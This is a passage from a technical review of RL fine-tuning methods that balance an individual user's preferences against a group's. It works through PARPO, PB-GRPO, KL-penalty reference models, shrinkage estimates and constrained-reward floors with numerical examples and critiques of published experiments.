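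The team tested the trained policies on 100 new characters and counted a conversation as successful if its score passed 0.70.

| Method | Highest reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 0.5149 | 38.50% |
| GRPO | 0.8625 | 54.63% |
| PB-GRPO | 0.9675 | 63.75% |

The highest reward can't be the best score of any single conversation, because 38.5% of REINFORCE++'s conversations passed 0.70. It may be the highest average reached in training. If so, PB-GRPO scored close to perfect with the characters it trained on but failed more than a third of the time with new ones.

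PB-GRPO's success rate is 9 points above GRPO's, probably more than sampling noise would produce, but each method had only one training run. The comparison also doesn't show that grouping by preference caused the gain, because sharing a standard deviation among any set of characters would stop GRPO from magnifying trivial differences. REINFORCE++ shares one across all characters, but it also compares each conversation with a global average, so it changes two things at once. A better test would keep PB-GRPO's formula and assign characters to groups at random, as Wang and colleagues did for P-GRPO.

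### Simulated users and real ones

The team at Amazon acknowledges that no people checked the judge's scores. The simulated users need checking too, because they can be easier to deal with than people. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. The simulated users volunteered more information, put up with mistakes and rarely showed frustration. Inferring an unstated wish from a terse or irritated person may therefore be much harder for a policy than inferring one from a simulated user in training.

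The choice of simulator also matters. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer, as much as PB-GRPO gained over GRPO. All three of Amazon's policies faced the same simulator, so this variation doesn't explain their ranking, but the ranking might change with a different simulator. Simulated users also represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately, so a policy trained on simulated users could neglect these speakers without the test results showing it.

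Some projects involve real people. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) fine-tunes its simulated user on real users' conversations to copy their style and preferences. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) learns general patterns from 1,000 simulated people, then adapts an assistant to individuals. In a study with 34 human participants, the assistant chose better moments to offer help than an untuned version did, and participants rated the interaction quality higher.

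## PARPO: separate general and personal scores, added with weights

P-GRPO trains on one reward, which measures how well a reply suits one user. PARPO (Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization) trains on a general reward for doing the task well, regardless of who asked, and a personal reward for suiting the user. It turns each reward into an advantage, multiplies each advantage by a weight and adds the results. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *From Correctness to Preference* (2026). Its explicit weights make it the clearest example of balancing one user's wishes against a shared standard.

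The general reward reflects a group preference only in a limited sense. It scores whether the reply completes the task, reasons coherently and follows a sound procedure, which nearly everybody wants. PARPO has no user groups and no rule for aggregating preferences. If two users want different things, neither one's wishes affect the other's general reward.

The policy is a tool-using agent, so this isn't open conversation either. It receives a request and a user's profile, calls tools such as a calendar or a shop search, and then answers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two people ask for a one-day trip in Tokyo. One would like museums and the other anime, but both need a plan that works.

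A policy that knows who is asking can please everyone in the earlier 80/20 example, instead of just the majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy never does worse than one that gives all users the same reply. But it does better only if users disagree about which reply they prefer. If half the users prefer reply A with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.9, both policies choose A.

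### Why the raw scores should not simply be added

Suppose the agent produces four replies to one request, and the standard deviation is 0.30 for their general scores and 0.05 for their personal scores. The table compares applying ordinary GRPO to the sum of the scores with computing separate GRPO advantages and then adding them, using equal weights in both cases.

| Reply | General score | Personal score | Advantage from the summed scores | Sum of separate advantages |
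|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, suits her | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Good work, doesn't suit her | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Poor work, suits her | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Poor work, doesn't suit her | 0.3 | 0.65 | −1.15 | −2 |

When the scores are summed, doing good work rather than poor work raises the advantage by 1.97, while a good personal fit rather than a bad one raises it by 0.33. The general score therefore has about six times the influence, purely because it varies more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Here the correlations are 0.99 for the general score and 0.16 for the personal score.

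In their experiments, they trained small models to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.99 for readability in Japanese with an output that contained no Japanese. When the target language was Chinese, 14.7% of the untrained model's outputs weren't in Chinese, and GRPO raised this to 68.7%. Normalising each reward separately reduced it to 5.6%.

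In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA proposed nearly the same remedy, but they were more concerned about lost information. (This is the GDPO that normalises several rewards, not the one about groups of people.) Suppose there are two replies and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one reply earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the other reply earns both. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantages in the second case. In a test of tool use with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five runs was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO.

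Both methods still require developers to choose weights. In the last column of the table, a reply that does the task but ignores the user's preferences gets an advantage of zero, and so does one that suits the user but fails at the task. Few developers would want to treat them equally. Weights of 0.7 for the general score and 0.3 for the personal score would give the two replies advantages of 0.4 and −0.4. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that any such sum still lets conflicting preferences interfere with each other. When both advantages are zero, for example, the policy learns from neither reply, even though one shows how to do the task and the other shows how to suit the user.

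### The two advantages

PARPO's general advantage, $A^{\text{base}}$, is the ordinary GRPO advantage, calculated from the general rewards in the reply set.

For the personal advantage, PARPO keeps a running mean $m_u$ and a running variance $v_u$ of each user's personal rewards. After every batch that includes the user, it updates them with the batch's mean and variance:

$$m_u \leftarrow \rho\, m_u + (1-\rho)\,\bar R_u, \qquad v_u \leftarrow \rho\, v_u + (1-\rho)\,\text{Var}(R_u).$$

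The baseline and the advantage are then

$$b_u = \max\big(\bar R_{\text{set}},\; m_u - \gamma_p\sqrt{v_u}\big), \qquad A^{\text{pers}} = \frac{R_{\text{pers}} - b_u}{\sqrt{v_u}},$$

where $\bar R_{\text{set}}$ is the average personal reward in the reply set. (PARPO also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Every token in the reply gets the same total,

$$A = w_{\text{base}}\,A^{\text{base}} + w_{\text{pers}}\,A^{\text{pers}},$$

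which goes into PPO's clipped objective. Any KL penalty is a separate term.

Suppose a user's rewards have a running mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and $\gamma_p$ is 1. The baseline then cannot fall below 0.60. If four replies earn 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, their average is 0.55, so the baseline is 0.60 and the advantages are 0.5, 0, −1 and −1.5. If the replies instead average 0.95, the baseline is 0.95.

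Zhang and colleagues write that the baseline can't drift too far above the user's past average, but taking a maximum sets only a lower limit. An upper limit would require a minimum, such as the smaller of $\bar R_{\text{set}}$ and $m_u + \gamma_p\sqrt{v_u}$. Their theorem about the baseline's accuracy doesn't resolve this discrepancy, because it covers a simpler baseline that uses only the user's history.

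The floor probably matters little. It lowers all the personal advantages in a set by the same amount, so, like P-GRPO's offset, it mostly cancels out over many sets.

Dividing by the user's usual spread has a more lasting effect. Personal taste matters little for a question about tomorrow's weather, so the personal scores of four replies might have a standard deviation of only 0.02. If the user's usual standard deviation is 0.10, the personal advantages have a standard deviation of 0.2, while the general advantages always have a standard deviation of 1 unless all the general scores are equal. With equal weights, general quality then has five times the influence. As in PB-GRPO, this avoids magnifying trivial differences, but the weights alone don't determine the balance for any single request. Ichihara and colleagues found some support for using a longer record. When they fixed each reward's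 mean and standard deviation in advance, the policy didn't sacrifice accuracy for readability either.

Zhang and colleagues justify using the user's own record differently. They argue that GRPO is biased because it compares each user's rewards with an average over all users. But GRPO makes no such comparison, since each set of replies is for a single user.

### What a weight changes

The paper and its appendices give no values for $w_{\text{base}}$, $w_{\text{pers}}$, $\rho$ or $\gamma_p$. The experiments don't vary the two reward weights, except by removing one of the rewards. So although PARPO has the most explicit balance between general and personal rewards, there is no published evidence on how to set the weights.

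Evidence from mathematics suggests that changing a reward's weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, which was the easier aim. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share. If suiting a user is easier than completing her task, for example because mentioning her hobbies is enough, a modest change in PARPO's weights might also have little effect.

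Liu and colleagues got better control by giving the length reward only for correct answers. With separately normalised advantages, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. An agent's developer could likewise give the personal reward only when the task succeeds.

*COPE* (2026), a method for learning from sparse user feedback, multiplies a task-completion score by a personalisation score. A reply that fails at the task therefore gets a total score of zero however well it suits the user, as does a reply that completes the task but has a personalisation score of zero. *PRISM* (2026), an agent framework unrelated to the dataset of the same name, uses a weighted sum with adjustable coefficients, as PARPO does.

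### A user's own interest and the pull of popularity

People often choose things because others have chosen them, so a record of someone's choices isn't a clean record of her taste. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, give the example of a bestselling bicycle. A sports lover buys it for its tyres or its speed, while an office worker buys it because it sells well. They model the strength of each choice as a sum:

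$$\text{score} = \text{interest} + \text{conformity}.$$

The sum alone isn't enough to work out its parts, since a score of 5 could be 4 + 1 or 1 + 4. But when someone picks an obscure film over a popular one, interest must explain the choice, because conformity would have favoured the popular film. Either cause could explain picking the popular film. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the interest part only on choices that go against popularity. On film ratings, with test data in which popular films were less dominant than in training, this raised the share of all relevant films that appeared in the top 20 recommendations from 12.9% to 16.3%. The result shows that the model relies less on popularity, but there was no record of anyone's true interest to check the interest part against.

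PARPO's personal reward model uses this idea. It builds a graph of users and the items they chose, much as CoPL does with replies, and obtains an embedding for each user. Two small networks turn this embedding into an interest vector and a conformity vector. Training is meant to give unpopular items more weight in the interest vector and popular items more weight in the conformity vector, and a penalty discourages the two vectors from overlapping. The model then combines the vectors and compares the result with an embedding of the agent's action. Conformity remains part of the personal reward, so the agent can still recommend bestsellers to someone who tends to like them.

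Zhang and colleagues caution that having two branches doesn't guarantee a true separation of taste from popularity, and that the overlap penalty isn't evidence of such a separation.

In the published formula, the interest loss for a chosen item with popularity $p$ between 0 and 1 contains the term $-\log e^{1-p}$, which equals $p - 1$. This term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it has no effect on the gradient. The same is true of the corresponding term in the conformity loss. As printed, the two branches therefore have the same objective, and only the overlap penalty and their random starting values make them differ. To emphasise unpopular items, the weight would have to multiply the loss, which the code may do.

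### Removing one part at a time

Most of the tests use ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants from *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2025). It combines 50 handwritten requests with 16 user profiles that a language model generated and people checked. A language model judges the agent's work, giving up to 5 points each for procedure, personalisation and proactivity (useful help beyond the request). The judge score is the total divided by 15.

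The policy in the table below is Qwen3-4B. The full system also has a memory that stores skills from earlier tasks and retrieves those that fit the user.

| Version | Personalisation | Proactivity | Procedure | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.23 | 3.48 | 3.84 | 0.7708 |
| No general reward | 3.77 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 0.7198 |
| No personal reward | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.73 | 0.7208 |
| Separate advantages, no user record | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.60 | 0.7247 |
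| Ordinary GRPO | 3.93 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 0.7225 |
| No neural reward model | 4.00 | 3.53 | 3.88 | 0.7604 |
| No interest branch | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.7188 |
| No conformity branch | 3.72 | 3.41 | 3.69 | 0.7214 |
| No memory | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 0.7006 |

The oddest result, in the second row, is that removing the general reward lowered the personalisation score from 4.23 to 3.77, even though the policy was then trained only to suit the user. Removing the personal reward lowered the score by about as much.

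One possible reason is that personalisation depends on competence. To recommend fruit that suits someone's diet and exercise, for example, the agent has to look up their health and workout records, and if it calls the wrong tool, it can't tailor the recommendation. But in that case the procedure score should have fallen at least as much, and it fell by only 0.17.

One of the judge's scores may also affect another. Hao and colleagues found that giving their judge a checklist improved its agreement with people on personalisation and proactivity but worsened it on procedure. They suspect this happened because the judge scored all three together. If incompleteness lowers the judge's scores generally, an incomplete answer will get a lower personalisation score too.

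A third possibility is that the two rewards largely measure the same thing. Both depend at least partly on a language model's assessment of the same work, so combining them may just give a less noisy signal than either alone. This would explain why removing either reward had almost the same effect on every score. Publishing the correlation between the two rewards would help test this. The ablation supports using both rewards, but it doesn't show that one controls general quality and the other personal fit.

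It is also surprising that separating the advantages without the user's running record scored 0.7247, hardly better than GRPO's 0.7225. Nearly all of PARPO's gain over GRPO therefore seems to come from that record. The floor should mostly cancel out, so the gain probably comes from the steadier scale. A version with the running variance but no floor would test this.

The neural reward model contributes little. Removing it entirely lowered the score by 0.010, while removing just one of its branches lowered it by about 0.05, which is hard to explain if each branch supplies useful information. ETAPP is also poorly suited to studying conformity, because its users are invented and were never influenced by a group.

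Some of these differences may be noise. The full system's scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test cases. If the scores for single cases have a standard deviation of about 1 point, each average has a standard error of about 0.12. In that case, the 0.47 fall in personalisation is probably real, but the order of the weaker versions is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs for this table.

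### Harder tasks and real merchants

PARPO's full version outscored rival systems on ETAPP, and its lead was larger on a harder set of tasks. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.798 on the hard set, while the strongest rival, SkillRL, which also learns reusable skills, scored 0.733. These scores include the benefit of PARPO's memory. Zhang and colleagues also compared the training methods without the memory or the neural reward model, and PARPO still earned higher rewards than GRPO and two GRPO variants.

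The hard set tests the model only on users and, in practice, requests that also appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues paired 200 requests with the same 16 users, shuffled the 3,200 combinations and kept a tenth for testing. On average, about 14 of the 16 versions of each request were in the training data. In Hao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, a model's proactivity score for new users rose by 78% on requests it had seen in training and by 44% on requests it hadn't.

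SJAgent, the third test, uses data from real merchants on 1688, a Chinese wholesale platform. The agent plans and writes market reports, and a language model judges them. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, PARPO scored 2.896 out of 4 for matching the merchant's profile, against 2.894 for the best rival training method and 3.886 for GPT-4o with no extra training. PARPO's gains on this test, the one with real users' data, came mainly from better evidence and analysis, with almost no gain in personalisation.

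### Fifteen experts and twenty tasks

Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 human experts to score how PARPO, SkillRL, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 20 ETAPP tasks. The experts did not know which system had written each answer. They rated PARPO highest on average, with its largest lead on relevance to the user, and four language-model judges also put it first. The human experts are a more independent check than ETAPP's judge, because PARPO trains on the kind of scores that judge gives.

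The PARPO paper acknowledges that the study is small. More experts would make each answer's rating more reliable, but the study would still have only 20 tasks. The experts also rated answers on someone else's behalf. In one task, they judged what would suit Jordan Carter, an invented 28-year-old blogger who wants cheaper alternatives to the items in her shopping cart. PARPO's answer listed the items with prices and savings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that it hadn't seen the cart and asked what was in it. This difference reflects tool use at least as much as the modelling of taste.

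The study compared complete systems, so it can't show whether people would notice the effect of the separate advantages. Testing that would require showing the experts answers from policies trained with different weights, preferably in reply to their own requests.

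## How the balance is set when a user and the group disagree

PARPO is the only one of these systems with explicit weights for a personal and a shared reward, and its paper gives no values for them. The others set the balance indirectly. To compare them, suppose the night-shift nurse asks a chat model to write a notice for her whole ward. She wants every detail in it, while her colleagues want it short. Giving the policy the user's identity doesn't solve this, because everyone will read the same notice. Reply A, the detailed notice, scores 1 for her and 0 for the group. Reply B, the short one, scores the reverse. Reply C is in between and scores 0.6 for both.

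### One conflict under different rules

Suppose reply A has a reward of 1 for the user and 0 for the group, reply B has the reverse, and reply C has 0.6 for both. A weighted sum multiplies the user's reward by $w$ and the group's by $1-w$, so A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$, and C scores 0.6 whatever the weight. A scores highest if $w$ is above 0.6, B if it is below 0.4, and C in between. The minimum rule scores each reply by the lower of its two rewards, so C always scores highest, with 0.6 against 0 for A and B.

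If C instead scores 0.4 for both sides, no weighted sum picks it, because either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5. Choosing the reply whose lower score is highest still picks C. But a policy that writes A and B equally often gives each side 0.5 on average, which is better for both than 0.4. MaxMin-RLHF compares average rewards, so it would favour this mixture.

The table shows the replies each rule favours if there is no KL penalty.

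| Rule | C scores 0.6 | C scores 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.7$ | A | A |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.5$ | C | A, B or any mixture of them |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.3$ | B | B |
| Minimum for each reply | C | C |
| Minimum of the averages | C | A and B equally often |
| User's reward only, as in P-GRPO | A | A |

APPA has no individual reward, but its formula could treat the nurse as one group and her colleagues as another. If the policy has served both equally well so far, APPA selects C at 0.6. At APPA's temperature of 0.1, though, the adaptive rule selects the worse-served side's favourite if the policy has served the two sides unequally by as little as about 0.012.

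Researchers disagree about how much a weighted sum can miss. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weights cannot reach every point on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where neither score can rise without the other falling. Their argument concerns fronts that curve inwards, as this one seems to when C scores 0.4. But a language model samples its replies at random, so it can mix A and B, and the average scores of those mixtures lie on the straight line between A and B, which passes above C. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that such mixtures cover the whole front, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random. So for average scores, the objection holds only to the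 extent that a real network can't represent the right mixture or training doesn't find it.

Xiong and Singh object that weighted sums rule out policies that favour the worst-off objective. In the example, a weight of 0.5 does allow the even mixture but doesn't favour it, because always writing A scores just as well. A developer who wants the even mixture needs either a different rule or a way to break the tie, such as a KL penalty.

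All these thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards. If the group's reward model gave scores half as large, a weighted sum would pick A over a C worth 0.6 once $w$ passed 0.43 instead of 0.6, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Normalising the two rewards separately, as PARPO does, would restore the original threshold.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the policy no longer jumps from one reply to another as the weights change. For a single prompt, training maximises

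$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

To find the best policy, multiply each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference model cancels and leaves

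$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds DPO on this formula. PPO approaches $\pi^*$ gradually, and a short run may end far from it.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about which replies are good, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence that updates it. This interpretation suits a group's reference model well, since that model describes what to expect before anything is known about the user.

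### Why a group's reference model acts as a group reward

Let $\pi_0$ be a common reference model and $\pi_g$ the group's. The objective with the group's model can be rewritten as

$$r_u - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_g} \;=\; r_u + \beta\log\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_0} - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}.$$

Penalising distance from the group's model is therefore the same as penalising distance from the common model and adding a group reward, $\log(\pi_g/\pi_0)$. This reward is positive for replies that the group's model writes more often than the common model does. The user's reward has a weight of 1 and the group's has a weight of $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ shifts the balance towards the group.

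Suppose the group's model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, while the user's reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies A's share by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so A's new probability is $1.48/(1.48+0.80)$, or 65%. With $\beta = 1$, it multiplies A's share by only 2.72.

| $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.72 | 50% | 50% |
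| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 29% | 71% |

Fu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2 in PAda-PPO, where the reward for a correct rating is 2 higher than for a wrong one. A fully trained policy that was certain of a user's rating would predict that rating more than 99.9% of the time, even if the group's model gave it a probability of 20%.

This hidden group reward measures how the group's model writes, which only partly reflects what the group likes. It adds up over every token, so favourite words and habits of phrasing also affect it. If $\pi_g$ was instead trained from $\pi_0$ on an explicit group reward $r_g$ with a penalty coefficient $\beta_g$, the combined policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r_u/\beta + r_g/\beta_g}$. The group's weight relative to the user's is then $\beta/\beta_g$, so a developer needs to know how both models were trained to work out the balance.

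*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that penalising distance from both the common model and the group's model is equivalent to penalising distance from a single reference model, the weighted geometric mean of the two. Suppose the common model writes A and B equally often and each penalty has a coefficient of 0.25. The combined reference model writes A 33% of the time, and the user's reward raises this to 79%, compared with 65% when a single penalty of 0.5 applies to distance from the group's model. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) notes that experiments on this result cover only two reference models, which is all this case requires.

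### When the group is a guess about the user

No conflict needs settling if the group serves only as evidence about someone the system hardly knows. The balance is then a matter of statistics. The standard estimate gives the user's own average the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

and the group's average the rest. Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between people, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one person's ratings around her own average, and $n$ is the number of ratings she has given. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. It is the same as the earlier formula with the constant $k$, and it shows what $k$ should be: $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

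*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimates these variances from the PRISM conversations, whose participants rated replies from 0 to 100. The variance between people's baseline ratings was 115.7, and the remaining standard deviation was 23.5, so $\sigma^2$ is about 552 and $k$ is about 4.8. A user's own data therefore gets a weight of 51% after 5 ratings and 91% after 50.

Raj then adjusted a shared reward model's scores to each of 1,394 users, shrinking both the user's baseline and the strength of the user's response to the score. This cut the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3. With 3 ratings per user, the adjustment did worse than ignoring the user's identity, but it helped from about 5 ratings onwards. Fitting each user separately needed about 20 ratings to do as well as ignoring identity. The adjustment made predictions worse for 28.1% of users. Users with unusual habits and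 few ratings are the most likely to get worse predictions, because shrinkage treats their differences mostly as noise.

Most of the improvement came from learning how generously each person rates. Adjusting the baseline alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method. The share of preferences predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%, because a baseline that is the same for every reply can't change which reply a user is predicted to prefer. The weights of 51% and 91% therefore apply to rating habits, and a developer would have to estimate separate variances for tastes.

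The group can be both evidence about the user and a party with its own interests, as on the nurse's ward. Its two roles then need separate terms:

$$r = w\big[\omega\,r_{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\,r_{\text{similar}}\big] + (1-w)\,r_{\text{group}}.$$

With $w = 0.7$ and Raj's variances, the weight on the nurse's own data would rise from 0.36 after 5 ratings to 0.64 after 50. The weight on her colleagues' preferences about the notice would stay at 0.3.

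### Sweeping the weights

Developers often choose weights and keep them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, gave four scores, including politeness and safety, equal weights in GRPO. They planned to raise the weight on safety if the trained model failed on sensitive prompts, but it didn't, so they kept the weights equal.

To find out what a weight does, one has to train a separate policy at each of several values and plot the user's average score against the group's on prompts kept out of training. In PAda-PPO, the setting to vary would be $\beta$. In APPA it would be the temperature, which controls the balance between groups, and in PARPO the two reward weights. P-GRPO has no such setting, since its group statistics mainly change the size of each update.

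Evenly spaced weights can miss most of the trade-off. The next table applies the formula for the best policy to the notice, with C at 0.4, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes the three replies equally often.

| User's weight | Share of A | User's average | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 79% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
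| 0.75 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Almost all of the change happens between 0.4 and 0.6, so further runs are most useful there. With runs only at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it would look as if only three outcomes were possible. A larger $\beta$ would spread the change over a wider range. Repeating some runs with different random seeds also shows whether neighbouring points really differ.

A developer can also compare weights without training a model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) had models write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest value of helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm. Average harm exceeded the limit when $\lambda$ was too low, while replies chosen with too high a $\lambda$ met the limit but lost more helpfulness than necessary. A developer could do the same with a user's reward and a group's reward to narrow the range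 of weights before training with PPO.

The number of groups also affects the balance. With a single group, the group reward is the population's average, and with one group per person, it is the same as the individual reward. Between these extremes, adding groups fits members' tastes better but leaves fewer comparisons to train each reward model. It is reasonable to add groups only while predictions of members' held-out choices improve, including for the smallest group.

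Splitting a group can also change its influence. If an average weights two groups equally and the developer splits one of them in half, that group's combined weight rises from a half to two thirds. Under the minimum rule, splitting a group doesn't by itself increase its influence, but a finer division may reveal a subgroup that the policy serves worse than any of the original groups.

### Setting a floor for the group

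Many developers will find it easier to say how badly the group may fare than to choose a weight. They can maximise the user's reward, minus the KL penalty, on the condition that the group's average reward is at least some floor $J_{\min}$. The standard method, due to Lagrange, trains on $r_u + \lambda r_g$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_{\min} - \bar r_g)\big),$$

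where $\bar r_g$ is the group's current average and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the group is below the floor and falls when it is above.

In a simple example, the policy can write only reply A, which the user prefers, or reply B, which the group prefers. The reference model writes them equally often, and $\beta = 0.5$. Without any group reward, the policy writes A 88% of the time. If the group's average score must be at least 0.4, A's share can't exceed 60%, and the learned multiplier on the group reward settles at about 0.80. A fixed multiplier of 0.3 would leave the group's average at 0.20, while a fixed multiplier of 2 would raise it to 0.88 but lower the user's average score. If the user's scores doubled in size, the learned multiplier would rise to 1.80 and the policy would still write A 60% of the time.

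Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a learned multiplier to balance helpfulness against harm. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds, and human judges found it more helpful and less harmful. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, apply the same idea to groups of people, maximising a target population's reward while keeping a protected group's reward at or above a minimum. The best policy in their analysis is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r_1+\lambda r_2)/\beta}$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on the protected group's reward. Their guarantees assume linear rewards and exact averages over prompts, which aren't available for a chat model.

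As with MaxMin-RLHF, the developer has to fix the reward's zero point before a floor of 0.4 is meaningful. Latham and Moharrami note that a floor relative to the reference model avoids this problem. In the example, the reference model gives the group 0.5, so the developer could allow a loss of 0.1. But both kinds of floor apply only on average, so a policy could meet either one by serving the group very well on easy prompts and ignoring its preferences on the prompts where the user and the group disagree most. A limit on dangerous medical advice would therefore need a check on every reply.

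Learned multipliers can also swing back and forth during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that their guarantees hold only for an average over the policies from training, and that averaging a large model's parameters in this way is not useful. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the policy breaks the limit. In the example, any fixed penalty above 0.80 would stop the policy at the floor, so even a penalty of 2 would not push the group up to 0.88. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes normalising the multipliers, which lets one constraint dominate an update when necessary without destabilising training.

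### Weights that change with progress

Other methods change the weights according to how training is going, with no floor. Lu and colleagues raise an objective's weight when its gradient is large and when improving it also helps the other objectives. The update is

$$w_i \propto w_i\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\,\nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k\Big),$$

where $\nabla J_i$ is the direction that improves objective $i$ fastest and $\eta/\mu$ sets the speed of the change. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear reasoning. The table gives their GRPO results, averaged over the best trade-offs from each run.

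| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The changing weights cut length by more than a fifth with no loss of accuracy. However, another experiment in the same paper, which used a different learning-rate schedule, got nearly the same result with fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity (0.837, 650 tokens and 0.970). Ordinary tuning may therefore achieve as much as changing the weights.

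The method also worked less well when objectives conflicted. Lu and colleagues report limited gains with two other 8-billion-parameter models, for which shorter answers were less accurate. The formula suggests that if a user's and a group's gradients pointed in opposite directions and the group's was twice as large, the group's weight would rise and the user's would fall. This would happen whether or not the group's preference should take priority.

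*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets each weight in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, so that rewards the policy already earns reliably count for less. On a tool-use test with a 3-billion-parameter model, SAW raised accuracy from 36.27% to 36.35% with GRPO, and from 35.58% to 36.62% when each reward was normalised separately. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reweights advantages as rewards saturate.

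If SAW were applied to preferences, its weights would depend on an arbitrary zero point. If the user's rewards average 0.7 and the group's average 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the group gets 70% of the weight. Adding 1 to all the group's scores changes nobody's preferences, but it lowers the group's weight to 35%. He and colleagues measure each reward from its lowest possible value, but a reward model fitted to comparisons has no such value. SAW lets developers multiply its weights by fixed priorities, so someone still has to decide how much the user and the group should each count.

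## How these models are evaluated, for users and for groups

A weight, a floor or a penalty sets how much a user and a group should each count, but only testing can show how each is affected in practice. Most published systems come with only one or two of the measurements needed for a proper test.

### What a test has to measure

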